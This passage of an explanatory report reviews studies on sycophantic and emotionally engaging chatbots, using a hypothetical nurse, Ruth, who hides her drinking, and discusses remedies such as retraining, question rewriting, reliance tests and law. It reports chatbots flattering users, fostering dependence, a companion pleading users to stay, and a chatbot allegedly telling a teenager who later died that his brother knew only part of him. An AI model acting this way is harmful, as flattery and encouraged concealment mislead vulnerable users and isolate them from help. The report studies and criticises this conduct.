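Study 3 tested how this affects the next conversation. Each of 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice, discussed the situation with one of the two chatbots, and then said how they expected a talk with that person to go. Those who had used the affirming chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the affirming group would have the stronger feeling about 57% of the time, compared with 50%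 if the chatbots had the same effect. The difference was somewhat larger when the chosen confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner, so the effect may be larger for Ruth's conversations with her sister than for those with her husband.

Feeling that one has talked enough is not a harm, since people hope for it from a good listener, and it may help someone who would otherwise lie awake going over a quarrel. But people lose out if they then skip a conversation with another person that would have led to something the chatbot can't provide, such as a lift to the doctor. Participants in Study 3 only predicted how a conversation would go, so the study can't show whether they went on to have it.

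### A higher standard for friends

Ruth's chatbot replies at once, at any length, and never turns the conversation to itself. If she gets used to this, her sister's "Well, have you talked to him?" may start to sound obtuse, although her sister has asked such questions for years. Ruth would then enjoy their talks less and might eventually seek them out less. On this account, satisfaction with other people falls before contact with them does, and an affirming chatbot reduces that satisfaction more than a neutral one.

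Early signs of this appeared in Study 3. People who had talked to the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand them, by 0.18 standard deviations. This effect was smaller than the one on feeling they had talked enough. It means that a random person who had talked to the affirming chatbot had a 55% chance of expecting to need more effort than a random person who had not.

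In Study 4, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about topics they picked from a list, which focused on possibly unwise actions such as neglecting sleep, refusing to help someone or coping in unhealthy ways.

Participants who used the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Both groups spent about as much time with other people and felt about as well understood by them. But people with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, while with the affirming chatbot the gap was only 0.13. This narrower gap accounted statistically for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.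 The pattern fits the idea that the affirming chatbot raised people's standard for feeling understood while their friends stayed the same. However, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, not how understood people felt, so some other effect of the affirming chatbot could have caused both the narrower gap and the lower satisfaction.

A chatbot that takes the user's side might also lower satisfaction by making the user think worse of other people. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a further experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the affirming chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Twelve such conversations might still have an effect.

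People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. Feeling understood by the AI helped to explain this difference, but feeling more certain did not.

These effects are small. Most people would not notice a 0.19-point difference in their own satisfaction, and satisfaction was a preregistered exploratory measure, not one of the four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for AI advice differed detectably between the affirming and neutral chatbots. The comparison also measures only the effect of making a chatbot affirming, not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

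People with weaker social networks did not respond differently on the main outcomes. This counts against the common assumption that flattery mainly affects isolated people, but the study may have missed a difference. The average effects were already small, and detecting a difference between groups takes a larger sample than detecting an average effect. A questionnaire about friends and relatives would also fail to identify someone like Ruth, who has both but hides her drinking from them.

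Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small changes could matter across hundreds of millions of users, but that depends on whether the changes last. If satisfaction keeps falling by a fifth of a point every three weeks, many friendships would be in trouble within a year. If it falls once and recovers when the novelty wears off, few people would be worse off.

### Whether the relief lasts

Four other trials followed people for weeks, each making a different comparison. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a person. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) varied what people discussed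 with a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports in full on the fourth trial, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran.

| Trial | Participants and length | Random comparison | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 new students, two weeks of daily use | Chatbot, fellow student or one-sentence journal | Only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness |
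| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, four weeks, every weekday | Friend-like or impersonal chatbot, emotional topics or politics | No difference between chatbots, slightly worse emotional health with emotional topics than with politics |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults, one 20-minute conversation | Personal problems or hobbies | Slightly worse straight after discussing problems, no difference two to three weeks later |
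| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks of daily use | Text or voice, personal or other topics | Slightly less lonely on average, but heavier users lonelier |

Only Li and colleagues compared a chatbot with a human partner. They designed their chatbot, Sam, to give consistent support based on relationship research, and they expected it to help. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) quotes Li as surprised that only the human partner helped. That partner was another first-year student, who might also have been looking for friends and could perhaps become one. This made the human partner appealing, and the comparison may be a poor guide to what happens when someone has a secret that a fellow student would find alarming.

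The chatbots did bring short-term relief. Li told 404 Media that people report feeling better when researchers ask them right after a conversation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's mood after a conversation was 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with a friend-like chatbot than with an impersonal one, but the benefit shrank over the month. Even brief relief is enough to reinforce avoidance. The relief still has value, and it is a problem only when people use it in place of help they need.

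Luettgau and colleagues found a much larger effect on what people did. Two to three weeks after their conversation with GPT-4o, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had. Participants might have exaggerated to please the researchers, and a filter had removed the few harmful replies before anyone saw them. Overall sycophancy did not predict who followed the advice, but flattery did when analysed separately. If Ruth's chatbot endorsed her weekend plan, the main danger would therefore be that she carried it out, which could happen after a single conversation, before she had come to rely on the chatbot.

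### Wanting it more and enjoying it less

Kirk and colleagues borrowed the distinction between liking and wanting from addiction research. The two normally go together, but a smoker can crave the twentieth cigarette of the day without much enjoying it. To test whether chatbots could have a similar effect, the researchers directly adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to seemingly eager for a relationship. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user. This friendliness is different from agreeing with the user, so the trial is evidence about friendliness more than about sycophancy.

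People rated the friend-like chatbots 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the impersonal ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, people became sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness was greater and grew faster with the friend-like chatbots. For 23% of participants, sadness rose while enjoyment fell. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friend-like chatbot instead of an impersonal one. The figure was one for every 11 when comparing people who discussed emotional topics with a friend-like chatbot to people who discussed politics with an impersonal one.

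Kirk and colleagues call the pattern a signal of dependency forming, which seems a strong claim. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sorry to lose something they didn't depend on. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the model, though some may just have been polite. The friend-like versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or anxiety compared with the impersonal ones. Attachment grew during the trial without any clear benefit, but the trial doesn't show the damage that would make reliance unhealthy.

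Kirk and colleagues' study also complicates the idea that chatbots raise the standard for friends. Its participants felt less connected to the AI and less understood by it as the weeks passed, whereas in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial the feeling of being understood grew. The two studies used different models and different questions. Kirk and colleagues also assigned topics, while Ibrahim and colleagues let participants choose from a list. If the feeling of being understood usually fades, friends should eventually compare well again.

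People's stated preferences moved towards AI in the OpenAI and MIT trial. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of its 981 participants, who said at the start and the end whether they would talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. After 28 days of personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% after conversations on topics people chose themselves, and negligible after impersonal conversations. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the shift was probably caused by the personal conversations and not just by a month of getting used to ChatGPT.

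Yet in the same trial, Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end than people who chose their own topics, after accounting for how long they used it. Apparently, a person can become more willing to confide in an AI without becoming more distressed at the thought of losing it.

### Do lonely people use AI more, or does AI make them lonelier?

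The trial's most worrying result is that people who spent longer each day with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not have caused these outcomes. The researchers controlled for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people used ChatGPT more and stayed lonely. Events during the month could still have affected both loneliness and use. For example, someone whose partner left in the second week would probably have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, even if the talking did no harm.

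The small average fall in loneliness is just as hard to interpret, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused it. The results also cover only the 981 of 2,539 recruits who completed the study.

Lonely people seem to use chatbots more emotionally. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over the trial's conversations and found more signs of emotion among people who had been lonelier at the start. They also analysed more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode, most rarely or never showed most of the signs, while a small number showed them in over half of their conversations. Over the following weeks, emotional use stayed level or declined for most heavy users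 and increased for a small group. The researchers could not say why, because they did not know what was happening in those people's lives.

Surveys taken at one point in time are weaker evidence still. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Perlis and colleagues that links generative AI use to depressive symptoms among US adults, and note that the direction of the link is unclear. Such a link could arise even if AI had no effect on anyone's mood. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of adults are depressed, and that 15% of depressed adults confide in AI every day, compared with 5% of other adults. Then 25% of daily users would be depressed, compared with 9% of everyone else.

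Chatbot use and loneliness may influence each other. Dunigan Folk, who worked on the experiment with new students, told 404 Media that the relationship was "suggestive of a negative feedback loop" but warned against describing it as a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could drive both. He compared chatbots to junk food, which is pleasant but doesn't nourish.

Randomised experiments provide the best evidence on this question, and they have not shown that a few minutes a day with a chatbot makes people lonelier. Li and colleagues' students were no worse off with Sam than with a journal. But the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so these experiments can't rule out harm from several hours a day. Researchers could hardly assign people to that much use, but they could pay a random half of existing heavy users to stop. In a similar experiment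 in 2018, economists paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. For now, there is better evidence that loneliness leads to emotional use of chatbots than that using them makes people lonely.

### Counting attachment

Trials of one or two thousand people would probably miss a serious harm that affected one user in a thousand. OpenAI estimates that heightened emotional attachment is about that rare, at 0.15% of weekly users. Luettgau and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at roughly 800 million in 2025, and 0.15% of them would be 1.2 million people.

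Such rare cases are hard to count accurately, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose one user in a thousand is attached in a way that would worry a clinician. A classifier that caught 80% of these users and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest would flag 0.18% of all users. More than half of those flags would be false alarms. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so expert judgement is not a firm standard either.

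The number might also understate the problem because it covers only one week. If different people show signs in different weeks, the share over a year would be higher. The estimate dates from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people fall into more than one group. These figures don't measure ChatGPT's effect on its users, who would include people in crisis even if it helped every one of them.

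### Signs of overreliance and the worst cases

Nguyen and colleagues list 14 signs of overreliance in what users of companion apps wrote. The most frequent, with 608 of 1,711 instances, was sharing details of one's private life. By that standard, Ruth showed a sign of overreliance when she mentioned Tuesday's drive. The researchers don't treat any single sign as proof of a problem, but this one would apply to nearly everyone who confides in a chatbot.

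More informative signs include users letting the AI decide whether their reactions were justified, becoming upset when it behaved differently, and telling it that only it could meet their needs. The clearest signs were also the rarest. In five conversations the user expressed no need to talk to other people, and in one the user kept returning compulsively. The researchers found only one instance of displacement, though someone who has stopped calling friends or family is unlikely to tell the chatbot.

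The signs of overreliance were also concentrated in a few conversations, with five containing 61% of all the messages that showed any. The most common harms were dependency and negative emotions, such as anger at the AI for not listening. Because dependency was counted as a harm, the link between reliance and harm is partly a matter of definition.

Families have described much worse outcomes in court and in testimony. Nguyen and colleagues recount the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. His mother alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from other activities. Shi and colleagues describe the US Senate testimony of the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the family, the chatbot told him that his brother might love him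 but had "only met the version of you you let him see", and that it had seen everything and was still his friend.

That reply turns concealment into a reason to keep concealing. Everyone with a hidden stigma has shown other people only part of themselves, so a chatbot could truthfully say the same to Ruth about her husband. But it would be true only because she hasn't told him, and it would seem truer with each night she confided in the chatbot. A friend who cared about her would instead encourage her to open up to someone else.

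Ibrahim and colleagues say public concern about sycophancy has focused mainly on these and similar cases, and on a study of chat logs by Moore and colleagues, *Characterizing delusional spirals through human-LLM chat logs*. Such cases can show in detail how a conversation went wrong, but not how often this happens, because they come to light through their outcomes. Suicide also rarely has a single cause. The cases aren't simply more severe versions of what the trials measured, either. A small fall in satisfaction with one's friends and a chatbot that sets itself above a boy's brother may need different explanations.

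### People who have nobody else

The evidence for benefits has the same problems as the lawsuits. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published in 2024, Maples and colleagues found that 30 credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. Most people who found Replika useless would have stopped using it and so missed the survey, and nobody knows what the 30 would have done without it. But it would be inconsistent to accept users' accounts of harm while dismissing their accounts of help.

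Experiments have also found shorter-lived benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, reported that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. The study measured loneliness close to the conversations, when Li agrees that people feel better. This result and the seemingly contradictory one with new students could both be correct if the relief is genuine but wears off.

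The trials may also underestimate the benefit to people who want an AI, because they assign one to participants whether or not they want one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants who had wanted an AI and got one felt more empathy from it, enjoyed the conversation more and were more satisfied than those who had wanted a human and got an AI. The AI's replies to both groups scored as equally empathetic on an automatic rating, so the difference apparently came from the participants. Li and colleagues' students had no say in whether they got Sam, so the average result could understate any benefit to those who would have chosen a chatbot.

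Averages can also hide large effects on a small group. Suppose 5% of people in a trial have nobody to confide in, and a chatbot improves their emotional health by half a standard deviation but does nothing for everyone else. The average would rise by 0.025 standard deviations, which is too little for any of these trials to detect. An equally large harm to another 5% would be just as hard to detect.

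Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts show that relief and reliance can occur in the same person. One woman, whose companion was an imagined romantic partner, told it that it had saved her and helped keep her alive. It had also encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. But she felt guilty for not spending more time with it, and feared it had lost interest in her. Another woman confided in a companion about her stepfather and mother, and said the conversations brought relief. When it suggested a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one, and that she was beginning to hate herself. She did take its advice to talk to other people about her problems, and said this had helped.

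A third user found the relief itself painful. She told her companion that she felt sad to be talking to an AI, because it seemed she had nobody else to turn to. The researchers counted this as a negative emotion arising from her reliance, but the companion may only have reminded her that she was already lonely, and removing it would not have given her a friend.

The same habit can also become harmful when a person's circumstances change. When Ruth first confided in the chatbot, she would otherwise have told nobody. Suppose that six months later her hospital starts a confidential scheme for staff who drink, and her fear of being found out eases enough that she would tell somebody if she had no chatbot. She is now in the middle range of the earlier example. She still opens the chatbot at one in the morning, and its replies are as kind as before, but using it now keeps her from a conversation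 she would otherwise have had with another person.

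## Reducing flattery while keeping AI safe to confide in

Making a chatbot colder or more critical is the simplest way to stop it flattering Ruth, but she chose it because she was afraid of being judged, and she might tell a harsher one nothing. In the worked example from the section on stigma, telling the AI was worth 3 − pc, where c is the harm of being judged and p is the chance of judgement, which was 2%. Suppose a developer makes the AI harsher, raising p to 12%. For the user with a c of 10, the AI is now worth 1.8 and a person 2.0, so she talks to the person, as critics of frictionless AI would hope. For the user with a c of 20, the AI is still worth 0.6, so she stays. But someone even more afraid of judgement, with a c of 30, tells nobody, because the AI is worth −0.6 to her and a person −6.

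Users who try to remove the flattery themselves can go too far. One Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues changed "You are" to "Be" in ChatGPT's personal instructions and found that it now sounded like Alexa. Developers face a similar risk. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document of test results published with the model, Anthropic reports that sycophancy has markedly improved since Sonnet 4.6, except for "wet blanket" responses.

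Some evidence suggests that developers can change how much a model agrees with users without changing its warmth. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), researchers adjusted models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken the assumption that the user wants emotional support. In all seven versions of the test, models validated the user more when this assumption was stronger. Their acceptance of the user's framing showed no reliable trend, rising in some versions and falling in others. A developer might therefore be able to keep the validation and separately train the model to question Ruth's account of her marriage. However, the same adjustment made replies less direct, and Ruth needs to hear plainly that stopping suddenly is dangerous.

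### A reply that accepts Ruth and questions her account

A better reply to Ruth's message might read like this:

"I'm glad you told me. It makes sense that you're ashamed of Tuesday, because your daughter could have been hurt, and it's good that you want to stop. I'd urge you not to stop all at once this weekend, though, because after two years of drinking this much, that can cause seizures. A doctor can help you do it safely. I've only heard your side of what happens at home, so I can't say how much your husband has to do with the drinking. How would he describe the last few months? You don't have to tell him tonight. Could you tell one person before Saturday, maybe your sister or a GP? I can help you work out what to say."

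In this reply, the chatbot accepts Ruth without agreeing with everything she says, as a good therapist would. It validates her shame by connecting it to the danger, so she doesn't have to choose between comfort and the truth. It also says that it has heard only one side, which is more honest than defending her husband with no knowledge of him. It suggests a human contact and offers to help. Without that offer, "talk to your doctor" could seem like a polite way of ending the conversation.

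The reply may still try to do too much at once. Advice that comes too early can feel like judgement, so asking how much Ruth drinks might be a better start. But she could close the window after one reply, and the seizure warning can't wait. A developer could put the warning in the first reply and leave the question about her husband for later.

### Retraining Claude on quarrels

Anthropic has tried to train this kind of steadiness into Claude. Its study of personal guidance had found more sycophancy when users pushed back, so the company identified how they did so, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and invented relationship problems based on these patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each problem, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's long description of how it wants Claude to behave, which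 warns that the model's behaviour may not always match. The procedure doesn't directly use users' approval, so it avoids the problem of people rating replies about their own quarrels.

Anthropic measured the result with what it calls a stress test. It took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It then gave part of each conversation to the new model as if that model had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. In Ruth's case, the model would appear to have already blamed her husband, and would have to write the next reply. Since Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, to do well it must disagree with replies that appear to be its own.

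Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship problems and also improved in other areas of personal guidance. When one user asked whether some text messages were clingy, the older Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That reply uses what the user has said without simply agreeing or disagreeing.

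Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because the two models also differed in many other ways. To find out, it would have to train Opus 4.7 both with and without the invented quarrels, keeping everything else the same, which would be expensive at that scale.

The choice of conversations could also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each flatter the user in ten of the same hundred conversations, but have only five of those ten in common. On a test made from the old model's ten failures, the new model fails five times, so its rate appears to have halved even though both models flatter equally often. The bias in Anthropic's test is probably smaller, because Anthropic drew on failures by several earlier versions of Claude. Even so, the test doesn't show that sycophancy in ordinary conversations about relationships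 has fallen from 25% to about 12%.

Training and testing also relied on automatic graders, which could miss the same subtle forms of agreement. Independent clinicians or couples therapists could check a sample, though they too would have only one side of each quarrel.

### Turning statements into questions

Another remedy changes the user's message before the model answers it. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each into 10 other versions with the same content, including plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two of these models graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

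Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while the other versions scored about 24 percentage points higher. Among these, scores rose with the user's certainty and were higher when the message used the first person than when it attributed the same view to "the user". Ruth's announcement that she will stop on her own is closest to a first-person conviction, the version most likely to get agreement.

The researchers then tested three approaches. In the first, a separate model turned the user's statement into a question and passed only the question to the answering model. In the second, the answering model rewrote the statement itself. In the third, the researchers only told the model not to be sycophantic. The paper's estimates imply that the odds of a reply scoring above any given level of sycophancy fell by about 81% with the separate model, 62% when one model did both steps, and 46% with the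 plain instruction.

Rewriting statements as questions could work well for Ruth's plan. "I'll stop on my own this weekend" becomes "Is it safe to stop suddenly after drinking a bottle of wine most nights for two years?", and a competent model will answer that it may not be. But if a separate model passes on only the question about alcohol, the answering model receives nothing about her shame, and she gets a correct reply that ignores most of her message. A product would have to rewrite the plan as a question and keep her shame in the message. Dubois and colleagues didn't measure whether users felt heard, and they used general questions that carried little risk of humiliation.

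The effect may also be weaker in personal conversations. For *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,400 requests for romantic advice as statements, conditionals, questions or commands. Grammatical form made no systematic difference to how sycophantic GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were. What the message implied mattered more, and differences appeared when the researchers rewrote messages to presuppose that the user was right. For example, "Am I wrong to check his phone after everything he's done?" is a question, but it implies that checking his phone is justified.

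Both models also accepted the user's framing more often after the follow-up "Are you sure?". The study's framing scores are not very reliable, because its AI graders often disagreed with the human ones. Still, the result suggests that any rewriting has to remove the user's assumptions. Removing them from someone's account of a marriage is much harder than rephrasing the account as a question.

Users can try to reduce flattery themselves. Some participants in Noshin and colleagues' study advised asking questions that don't hint at the hoped-for answer, or asking "What am I overlooking?" This is free, but it requires users to want disagreement. At one in the morning, Ruth mainly wants comfort, so a remedy that depends on her wording will probably fail when she most needs it.

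### Whether the training carries over

AI systems might help reduce flattery if human researchers can't fix every form of it one at a time. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten faults, including sycophancy, in small open models. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the scores. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

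The best methods improved scores on tests the agents had never seen and also worked on larger models. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score across the ten faults. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents improved on the usual version of this technique by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote those answers, which produced cleaner training examples.

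However, this study defined sycophancy as abandoning a true answer because the user believed something else. Its tests were therefore closer to asking for the capital of France than to discussing Ruth's marriage. A model trained to maintain that sudden withdrawal is dangerous might still accept that her husband causes her drinking, since no fact in the conversation contradicts it. The model that the agents trained was also small, with about two billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

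Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has given a more general reason for caution. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successes above are consistent with this because the new situations were fairly similar to the old ones. Opus 4.7 improved in other areas of personal guidance, and the agents' methods carried over to other tests of the same fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also found that improving a model on only one test did not produce a fix that generalised. They did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training, which commercial models usually go through.

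The newest Claude models do not show steady progress on related measures. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported user well-being results similar to those of earlier models, with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these regressions by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds in its own app. Its July system card for Opus 5 reported that the model was comparable to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests, which include well-being, as mixed compared with Mythos 5. These tests cover much more than flattery, but they suggest that a newer model isn't necessarily a safer confidant.

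Fixes in an app's system prompt also protect only the people who use that app. A company that builds a companion on the same model has to write its own instructions, so its users may not benefit. Klem and Peters found that an app can be more flattering than its underlying model. Developers therefore need to test each product people use, and repeat the tests often as new versions come out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another version on 9 November, five months after Fable 5.

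### Testing replies for emotional reliance

A chatbot can also encourage reliance without flattering anyone, for example by telling Ruth that it will always be there and that nobody else understands her. OpenAI has tested for this separately since October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the test, in which a model responds to difficult conversations with users who show signs of emotional reliance, and another model grades the replies. A reply fails if it breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The test grades only the reply, not the user's condition, so a reply to a very dependent user can pass.

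GPT-5's score rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version to 97.6% for October's. OpenAI also published two other measures of the update, and the three suggest quite different amounts of improvement.

| Measure | Comparison | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test on more than 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5 from August | About 95% |
| Estimate from real ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5 from August | About 80% |
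| Experts' ratings of hard conversations | GPT-4o | 42% |

The experts compared the update with a different model, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI also built the automatic test around cases where its existing models did poorly, and used the same written guides to train the new model and to judge it. A model that had learned the guides would be expected to score much higher on such a test. The higher score doesn't show that the guides are right, and even clinicians sometimes disagree about that. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary conversations.

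OpenAI's example of a good reply is to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. The chatbot thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people offer, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The question could be the most useful part. If Ruth answered that nobody can look disgusted at her through a screen, the chatbot would learn that she fears judgement and could help her pick the person least likely to condemn her. General praise of human company would help her less, because she already has a family and fears what they would think.

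A model could pass this test and still flatter Ruth, by urging her to spend more time with her sister while agreeing that her husband is entirely to blame. A passing reply also doesn't show that anyone acted on it. In Anthropic's study, 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned having also turned to family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The company notes that transcripts can't show whom the rest would have asked without Claude. To test whether chatbots reduce unhealthy reliance, researchers would have to follow up with users after the conversation and find out whether they spoke to anybody.

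### From a chatbot to a person

Two studies looked at what happened after people used chatbots designed to lead them to a professional. Yi-Chieh Lee, Naomi Yamashita and Yun Huang (2020) had 47 people talk to a chatbot for several weeks. The chatbot told some participants a lot about itself, others a little and others nothing. The researchers then introduced a mental health professional and asked whether participants would share with the professional what they had told the chatbot. Participants could add to, edit or delete anything before sharing it.

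People kept disclosing to the chatbot as deeply as before, even though a professional would now read what they wrote. Those whose chatbot had disclosed more about itself also disclosed more deeply to the professional. For someone like Ruth, the option to edit may matter most. She could write about Tuesday's drive when only the chatbot would reply, then decide later how much of it a doctor should see. She also wouldn't have to say it aloud for the first time in a consulting room.

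The study was small, and its participants had agreed to take part in research that asked them to disclose. The researchers also supplied the professional, who had none of the power over participants' jobs or children that Ruth fears. A chatbot that confides in its users is making up what it tells them, which is a dubious way to build trust. It would be better to keep the editing step and drop the chatbot's invented disclosures.

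Johanna Habicht and colleagues (2024) studied a far larger system in England, where people can refer themselves to the health service for talking therapy. Some services let them do this through a chatbot, which collected information about their symptoms for clinicians. The study covered 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% at services that adopted the chatbot, compared with 6% at similar services that didn't. The rise was 29% among people from ethnic minorities and 179% among non-binary people, though few non-binary people had been referred before.

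The researchers also analysed written feedback from more than 42,000 people, some of whom valued not having to deal with a human at this stage. So not having a listener who might judge them may have helped people reach human care, as stigma research would predict. The evidence is not conclusive, because the services chose whether to adopt the chatbot and may have differed in other ways. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, the company that makes it. People who are referred can also still drop out before treatment starts.

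Such a chatbot has little reason to flatter anyone, because its task ends with the referral. General assistants have no such end point, but they may be able to do some of the same work. Most participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed a chatbot's advice on a personal problem. If people are even half as likely to act on "tell your sister", it could be among the most useful things a chatbot says. But confessing is harder than following most advice, and a user who hears the suggestion every night may start to feel unwanted. The chatbot would do better to help Ruth draft a message, then ask the next day how it went.

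The suggestion also has to be realistic. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Telling these users to find a therapist doesn't help. The chatbot might help by suggesting a free helpline, a peer group or a sympathetic relative, if it first finds out what is available.

### Break reminders and trusted contacts

Developers can also add safeguards around the conversation. By October 2025, OpenAI had added reminders to take a break during long sessions, expanded access to crisis hotlines, and started moving sensitive conversations to safer models. The company has not reported whether the reminders change how long people stay or whether they talk to anyone else.

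Reminders may not help much. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, even the heaviest users' daily conversations were probably too short to trigger one. If Ruth came to rely on a chatbot, it would be through short nightly conversations, which wouldn't trigger one either. A reminder could give someone who spends hours with a chatbot a chance to leave, but it will do little if the chatbot's next message is a plea to stay, as happens in some companion apps. Researchers could easily test reminders by showing them to a random half of heavy users and comparing both groups' use and social contact a month later.

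Trusted contacts are more promising for emergencies because a friend who is notified can visit. OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) that adults would soon be able to name someone for ChatGPT to notify when they may need support. Parents could already receive safety notifications about their teenagers.

But the feature requires users to give up some of the secrecy that drew them to the chatbot. In the worked example, the user with a c of 20 stops telling the AI anything once she thinks the chance of exposure is above 15%. If Ruth believed that a frank answer about her drinking might alert her husband, she would write more carefully or not at all. Making the feature voluntary protects her from that, but the people with the most to hide are the least likely to switch it on. It would help to tell users exactly what triggers a notification and what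 it contains, and to let them name someone outside the family.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots, mostly out of concern about suicide and children's safety. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. It is debatable whether the law covers a general assistant that Ruth confides in.

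An operator must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue, and from July 2027 operators must report each year on their crisis referrals. A New York law in force since November 2025 has a similar requirement for crises and requires that adults, too, be reminded that they are not talking to a human.

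None of this addresses flattery. A chatbot could remind Ruth every three hours that it is a machine and otherwise keep agreeing with her about her husband. The reminder might not weaken her trust, since many people consider a machine more objective than a person. An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to take steps against features that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

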